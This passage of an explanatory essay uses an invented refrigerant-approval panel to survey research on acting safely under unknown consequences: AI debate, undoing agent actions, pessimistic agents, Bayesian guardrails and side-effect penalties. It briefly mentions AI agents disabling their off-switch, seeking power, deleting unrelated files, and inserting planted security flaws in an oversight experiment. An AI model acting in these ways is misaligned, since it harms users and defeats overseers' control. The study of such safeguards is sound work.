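| A thousand small design changes together remove a safety margin. | An accident when the margin runs out | Only if someone measures the total effect in time |

Buhl and colleagues recognise the problem in the last row. They warn that debates may miss errors that look harmless one at a time but do harm together, and say that other methods may be necessary.

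Staged release is partly an attempt to make a high-stakes decision low-stakes. If the refrigerant panel permits 10,000 appliances instead of 100 million, it reduces *L*. But if a harm takes twenty years to appear, *k* includes every approval during those years, so smaller releases help little if the panel keeps approving more before the results arrive.

### What people can undo

An overseer who finds a harm also needs a way to stop it and repair the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an automatic off-switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier condition, needs a clearly defined safe state, and an AI agent's actions may have left none.

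*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public message, for example, does not make its readers forget it.

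Restoring the old state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else make a legitimate change, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which erased the other person's work. A method that merged the two versions kept changes to separate paragraphs but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. These were small tests on artificial files, and a power grid or a field would be harder to restore.

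People may also disagree about which actions they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft ratings of how hard software tools' actions are to undo with a review that one of them made with AI help. The ratings matched for only 75 of 148 tools, and the review rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the rarest capability in AI agents with lasting memory, and finds that even fewer systems can undo effects in the outside world.

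A grid operator can reinstall a controller's old software in minutes, but to restore power after a blackout, staff must still restart generators and reconnect regions in a workable order. The refrigerant panel can stop sales and recall appliances, but not recover gas that has already leaked. Before the first release, it should therefore have researchers measure the soil, water and air, and find out whether anyone could remove the breakdown products. The measurements would give later researchers a baseline even if nobody could restore the original conditions.

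### Choosing an experiment by debate

Debaters can help the panel decide what to measure, though they cannot supply a missing measurement. Buhl and colleagues already include debates about whether an action is the right next step in a research project. The refrigerant panel could ask the designer and its critic to propose experiments, predict the results and explain why their predictions differ.

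Suppose the critic suggests that a soil microbe converts the acid into something that stunts wheat. The panel thinks there is a 20 percent chance this is true and has time for one experiment. The designer proposes another rat study, while the critic wants to grow wheat with a hundred times the expected dose of acid. Questioning produces two more options, which are to grow wheat at the expected dose in either sterilised soil or fresh soil from several farms.

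The panel asks how likely each experiment is to show damage if the critic is right and if the critic is wrong. It can then calculate how the result would change its 20 percent estimate. The last column gives the average reduction in the panel's uncertainty, in bits. All the figures are invented.

| Experiment | Chance of damage if the critic is right | Chance of damage if the critic is wrong | Estimate if damage appears | Estimate if none appears | Information (bits) |
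|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Sterilised soil | 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% | 0.005 |
| Very high dose | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% | 0.05 |
| Fresh soil | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 0.35 |

The panel should choose fresh soil. If the experiment shows damage, the calculation for this row is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

The rat study would probably produce a reassuring result whether or not the microbe existed. The very high dose would probably damage the wheat, but the acid might do that without any microbe. Each debater has proposed the experiment most likely to help its own side, and each has a reason to expose the weakness in the other's. A debater who points out that any acid kills wheat at a hundred times the expected dose helps the panel, whatever its motive.

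The debaters may still estimate these chances poorly. If fresh soil would reveal a real harm only half the time, a clean result would lower the panel's estimate to about 12 percent instead of 5. The panel can check such figures by testing a substance known to stunt wheat, which should cause visible damage under the same conditions. It can also record the debaters' predictions and reward the more accurate debater after the experiment, so that the reward depends on an observation instead of the panel's opinion.

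This method focuses on questions the debaters disagree about, so it would not lead to a test on bees if both wrongly believed the gas was harmless to insects. The panel should therefore set aside some time and money for broad measurements that neither debater requested, especially in places and seasons where nobody has collected data. Long-running measurements of this kind revealed the ozone loss over Antarctica. The refrigerant panel could monitor insects, water and several crops around the first appliances, and keep samples so later researchers can test them for substances nobody yet knows to look for.

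## Deciding when the consequences remain unknown

Even after debates, reviews and trials, the panel will not know all of the refrigerant's effects, but it must still approve the refrigerant, limit its use or refuse it. Researchers have proposed several formal rules for acting safely when some consequences are unknown. They wrote the rules for AI agents that choose one action after another, but the panel could reason in the same way. The rules differ mainly in what someone must already know for them to work.

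### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids disasters its designers never specified. The agent has many world-models, each of which predicts what will follow from any series of actions. It assigns each model a probability of being true and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. Before acting, it takes the most probable models in order until their probabilities add up to more than a fraction *β*, say 99 percent. For each possible plan, it works out the result under the least favourable of these models, then chooses the plan whose worst result is best.

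Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human expert. It does this when the mentor seems likely to do better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

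The safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened before. For each such event, the collection includes a "doomsday" model that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Nothing the agent observes before *E* can favour the true model over this one, because the two make identical predictions. While the agent takes the doomsday model into account, any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. If the doomsday model starts with weight *w*, the chance that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time on its own is at most

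(1 − *β*) / *w*

Suppose *w* is one in 10,000. If *β* is 99.9999 percent, the chance is at most 1 percent. If *β* is 99 percent, the formula gives 100, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Someone therefore has to choose *β*, even though no one has to describe the disaster, and the right choice depends on the weight of a model that nobody has thought about.

The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter suggest a collection of models so broad that it almost certainly includes the true world, but no computer could do the calculations it would require. They hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefit.

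The mentor is a greater difficulty for the refrigerant panel. Releasing a new gas worldwide is unprecedented, so a pessimistic enough agent would leave the decision to its mentor, in this case the panel. The theorem places no limit on what the mentor does, and a mentor in 1930 would probably have approved CFCs. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may never cause a certain disaster and still fail to recognise a plan that leads to it. The panel's members have never contaminated the world's farmland, but they might still miss the danger in a six-thousand-page file.

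Asking for help also takes people's time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. The simulated person could already recognise lava, so the result does not show that an agent can learn to ask about dangers that neither it nor the person recognises.

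### A cautious limit on the probability of harm

A *guardrail* is a check that blocks an action if its estimated chance of harm is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain their version by imagining a committee whose members hold different theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who correctly predicts harm. If the committee instead acts on its most alarmed member's estimate, it can't underestimate the risk, but a single eccentric theory could block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore ignore theories that the evidence has made very improbable.

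Their rule ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. Suppose the true theory started with weight *w*, and *α* is less than *δ* × *w*. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept

and this holds for every action the guardrail considers. The table gives invented theories about the refrigerant before any new tests.

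| Theory | Weight | Chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| The acid is harmless in the expected amounts. | 90% | 0.1% |
| The acid damages some sensitive crops. | 8% | 5% |
| A soil microbe turns the acid into something worse. | 2% | 80% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 2.1 percent. If *α* is 0.05, the rule drops the microbe theory and gives a limit of 5 percent. If *α* is 0.01, it keeps the theory and gives a limit of 80 percent. To be 95 percent sure of keeping a true theory with a starting weight of 2 percent, the panel would need *α* below 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. It would then have to treat severe harm as 80 percent likely because of a theory that is probably false.

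If nobody has thought of the microbe, the table has only two rows, and the limit is 5 percent however small *α* is. The guarantee then does not apply, because the true theory has no weight. The guardrail also needs data informative about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to produce them. They warn that "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" are different theories that fit the data equally well until some harm goes unrecorded, after which the wrong theory fits better.

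Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simple game in which an agent makes up to 25 choices among ten options. The game ends in an explosion if a reward is too large. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small *α* blocked almost every choice, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, it blocked few choices and explosions were common. At intermediate settings it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A limit on each action may not be enough, because a 10 percent chance of an explosion on each of 25 choices gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion during the game.

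In 2025 Bengio and other researchers proposed a more ambitious system called Scientist AI, which would generate theories to explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One suggested use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Such a system might come up with the microbe theory when no person had, but it would still need soil data to learn whether it was true.

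### Penalties for side effects

The pessimistic agent needs a reward to maximise, and the Bayesian guardrail needs a definition of harm. Other researchers have tried to discourage all large changes, so that nobody has to list the bad ones. Harmful side effects already arise with AI agents that write software. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for when an agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files. The user may not notice because the task succeeded.

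Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach. In its simplest form, the penalty is

(1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*₁(*s*), 0)

where the sum covers all *N* possible states *s*. *R*₀(*s*) is 1 if the agent could still reach *s* after doing nothing, and 0 otherwise. *R*₁(*s*) is the same for the action under consideration.

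Suppose a robot can stand in four places in a room with a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. The robot can reach all eight while the vase is whole, but only the four with a broken vase once it breaks. The penalty for breaking it is the fraction of states lost, which is 4/8, or 0.5. The robot earns 10 for taking a short path through the vase and 9 for going round it. If the designers multiply the penalty by 4, the short path is worth only 8, so the robot goes round. A cooking robot with the same penalty for breaking eggs would still make an omelette worth 10, because the remaining 8 is more than the 0 it would earn by doing nothing. The designers don't have to tell either robot whether the breakage is acceptable.

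*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes penalising an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The penalty applies to improvements as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough for the method to work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method also scales to complex environments.

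The agent's behavior depends on what the designers compare its actions with. If they compare an action with the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant may take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If they compare it with a world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for one step. But an action's effects may come later, so the agent has to predict what will follow. In their experiments, they gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The exact calculation is too large for anything more complex than the simulated grids they used.

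A model that leaves out the soil microbe would predict no loss of farmland, so the penalty would not account for that loss. But the model might correctly predthat nobody can remove the gas from the air after its release. The earlier atmosphere could then not be restored, and the penalty would apply even if nobody knew of any harm. The panel can use this idea without a formula by asking how anyone would get the gas back. An engineer in 1930 could have asked the same about CFCs. A harmless gas that stayed in the air would receive the same penalty, so being unable to remove a gas is a reason for caution but not evidence of damage.

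Some software already applies a rough version of this rule. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard that blocks an AI agent's actions if they are hard to reverse. It also points out that the standard labels for destructive tools are only advisory.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the extra goals with scores from a group of weaker AI overseers. The system penalizes an action if its scores differ from those of a cautious alternative. It gives the penalty more weight after each harmful outcome and less after each harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. The overseers don't have to agree on what the harm is, but someone has to observe it afterwards. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

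The table compares what each approach needs.

| Approach | What somebody has to know | What happens if nobody has thought of the soil microbe |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | A collection of models that includes the true world, and a mentor who will not cause the disaster | The agent passes the unprecedented release to the panel. |
| Bayesian guardrail | A set of theories that includes the true one, and data about harm | The limit on the risk may be far too low. |
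| Side-effect penalty | A model that predicts the change | The penalty covers the lasting gas but not the lost harvests. |
| Adjustable penalty from overseers | Which past actions did harm, and a safe alternative | The penalty gains weight only after someone notices the damage. |

### The cost of refusing good proposals

Overman and Bayati's experiment gives one measure of what is lost by being cautious. An AI agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 programming problems. On about half the problems, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The table shows the results of different rules for selecting a solution.

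| Selection rule | Problems solved | Flawed solutions chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least thorough solution | 12.0% | 0% |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Penalty with a 25% target | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Always choose the most thorough solution | 29.0% | 55.0% |

With complete safety, the agent solved fewer than half as many problems. It had also spent the least effort on the safe solution, so the figures do not separate the effect of avoiding the flaws from the effect of lower effort.

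The method assumes that the cautious alternative does no harm, but refusing the refrigerant leaves climate-warming fluids in use. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which classifies harms caused by AI agents, includes inaction and missed opportunities. The panel should likewise estimate the harm refusal would cause.

Suppose the new refrigerant would bring 100 more units of benefit than the present fluids, through lower electricity use and less warming. With probability *p*, it also causes severe harm of 5,000 units. Approval is then worth 100 − 5,000*p* on average, and refusal is worth 0. If these are the only choices, the panel should approve when *p* is below 2 percent.

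The panel could also wait two years for a soil trial, which would reduce the benefit to 90 units. Suppose the trial shows damage 80 percent of the time if the refrigerant is harmful and 5 percent of the time if it is not. If the panel approves only after a clean result, waiting is worth

0.95 × (1 − *p*) × 90 + 0.2 × *p* × (90 − 5,000) = 85.5 − 1,067.5*p*

The table gives the average value of each choice.

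| Chance of severe harm | Approve now | Trial first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 84 | 0 |
| 1% | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| 3% | −50 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | −400 | −21 | 0 |

The best choice changes from approval to a trial when *p* reaches about 0.4 percent, and from a trial to refusal at about 8 percent. If the harm were ten times as bad, these thresholds would fall to about 0.04 and 0.8 percent. If two years of delay removed half the benefit instead of a tenth, the panel should approve at once when *p* is below about 1.3 percent.

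The trial is worth the wait only if it can detect the harm. If the damage takes forty years to appear, a harmful refrigerant might pass the trial as often as a harmless one. The trial would then never be the best choice, and the panel would again approve when *p* is below 2 percent and refuse when it is above.

The decision also depends on how the panel treats unlikely theories. The same three theories give the weighted average of 2.1 percent in the earlier table and the cautious limit of 80 percent. The average favours the trial, which is worth about 63 units, while the limit favours refusal. A panel that uses the average accepts some risk of disaster in return for the expected benefit, but using the limit will lead it to refuse many harmless products to avoid a few terrible ones. The panel cannot use the calculation to decide which approach to prefer.

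### The argument over precaution

Governments have argued about such decisions for decades under the name of the *precautionary principle*. A mild version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective protection against possible serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its proposer has shown that it is safe.

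The case for precaution rests largely on irreversibility. If the panel wrongly refuses the refrigerant, it can reverse the decision later and lose only the benefits of the years between, whereas nobody can take the gas back after a wrong approval. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more. The trial in the example has this kind of value. Supporters of precaution can also point out that risk estimates usually omit harms nobody has thought of.

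The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict principle gives no guidance, because refusal carries risks too and the principle would forbid that as well. Delay can also kill people. Germany closed nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident and burned more coal instead. In 2022 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this switch cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly because air pollution from coal raised the risk of death. This is good evidence that caution can do harm, but it is a weaker guide to the refrigerant, because people had decades of experience with both nuclear power and coal and could estimate the risks of each.

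The history of CFCs gives reasons both for and against waiting when the consequences are unknown. If a panel had refused CFCs in 1930, people would have kept using more dangerous refrigerators, and the panel would have waited more than forty years for the argument that justified its decision. But CFCs spread around the world before anyone understood their effects. Waiting would have helped only if someone had used the time to find out where the gas went.

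The case for precaution is therefore strongest when a mistake would be permanent and widespread, and when research during the delay could change the decision. It is much weaker for an AI controller on a single street's power supply, where the operator can restore the old software within hours. A panel that demanded the same proof in both cases would give up many benefits for little extra safety.

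### Who should bear the burden of proof

The threat of a later lawsuit is a poor substitute for scrutiny before release, because a company that profits from a product may have little reason to worry about harm to others. Suppose the refrigerant's developer receives 60 of the 100 units of benefit but pays for only 1 percent of any damage. Even if the severe harm were certain, the developer would pay 50 units and still profit from selling the fluid. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would profit on average only if the chance of harm were below 1.2 percent. But if it would go bankrupt after losing 200 units, that limit rises to 30 percent.

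Farmers downwind did not take part in the decision and cannot refuse the gas. The developer chose the molecule, controls most of the evidence and can design the tests, so it should bear the burden of proof and pay for independent trials and monitoring. European chemicals law adopted a similar principle in 2007, when it began requiring companies to supply safety data before selling most chemicals in quantity. In the United States, companies could for decades start making a new chemical if the regulator did not act within a review period. Since 2016, the regulator has had to decide on each new chemical before companies can start making it.

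The developer cannot prove that no unknown harm exists, so a panel that required such proof would refuse everything. The panel can reasonably ask for evidence that the listed hazards are acceptable, that an independent search has found no others, and that someone can detect and stop damage before it becomes widespread. If nobody can stop or repair the damage, the panel should require stronger evidence of safety or permit only uses in which the fluid cannot escape.

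People outside the decision also suffer when a panel refuses something useful. A family that cannot afford to run an air conditioner during a heatwave has no more say in the decision than the farmer. Those who favour refusal should therefore have to estimate how much harm refusal would do and say what evidence would change their minds. They should not have to identify the unknown harm that approval might cause, since nobody can do that.

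Wrong refusals are also harder to discover than wrong approvals. Somebody will eventually measure the loss if the refrigerant ruins harvests, but nobody will ever observe the benefits of a harmless fluid that the panel refused. The panel should therefore set a date to review any refusal and name someone to carry out the missing experiments before then.
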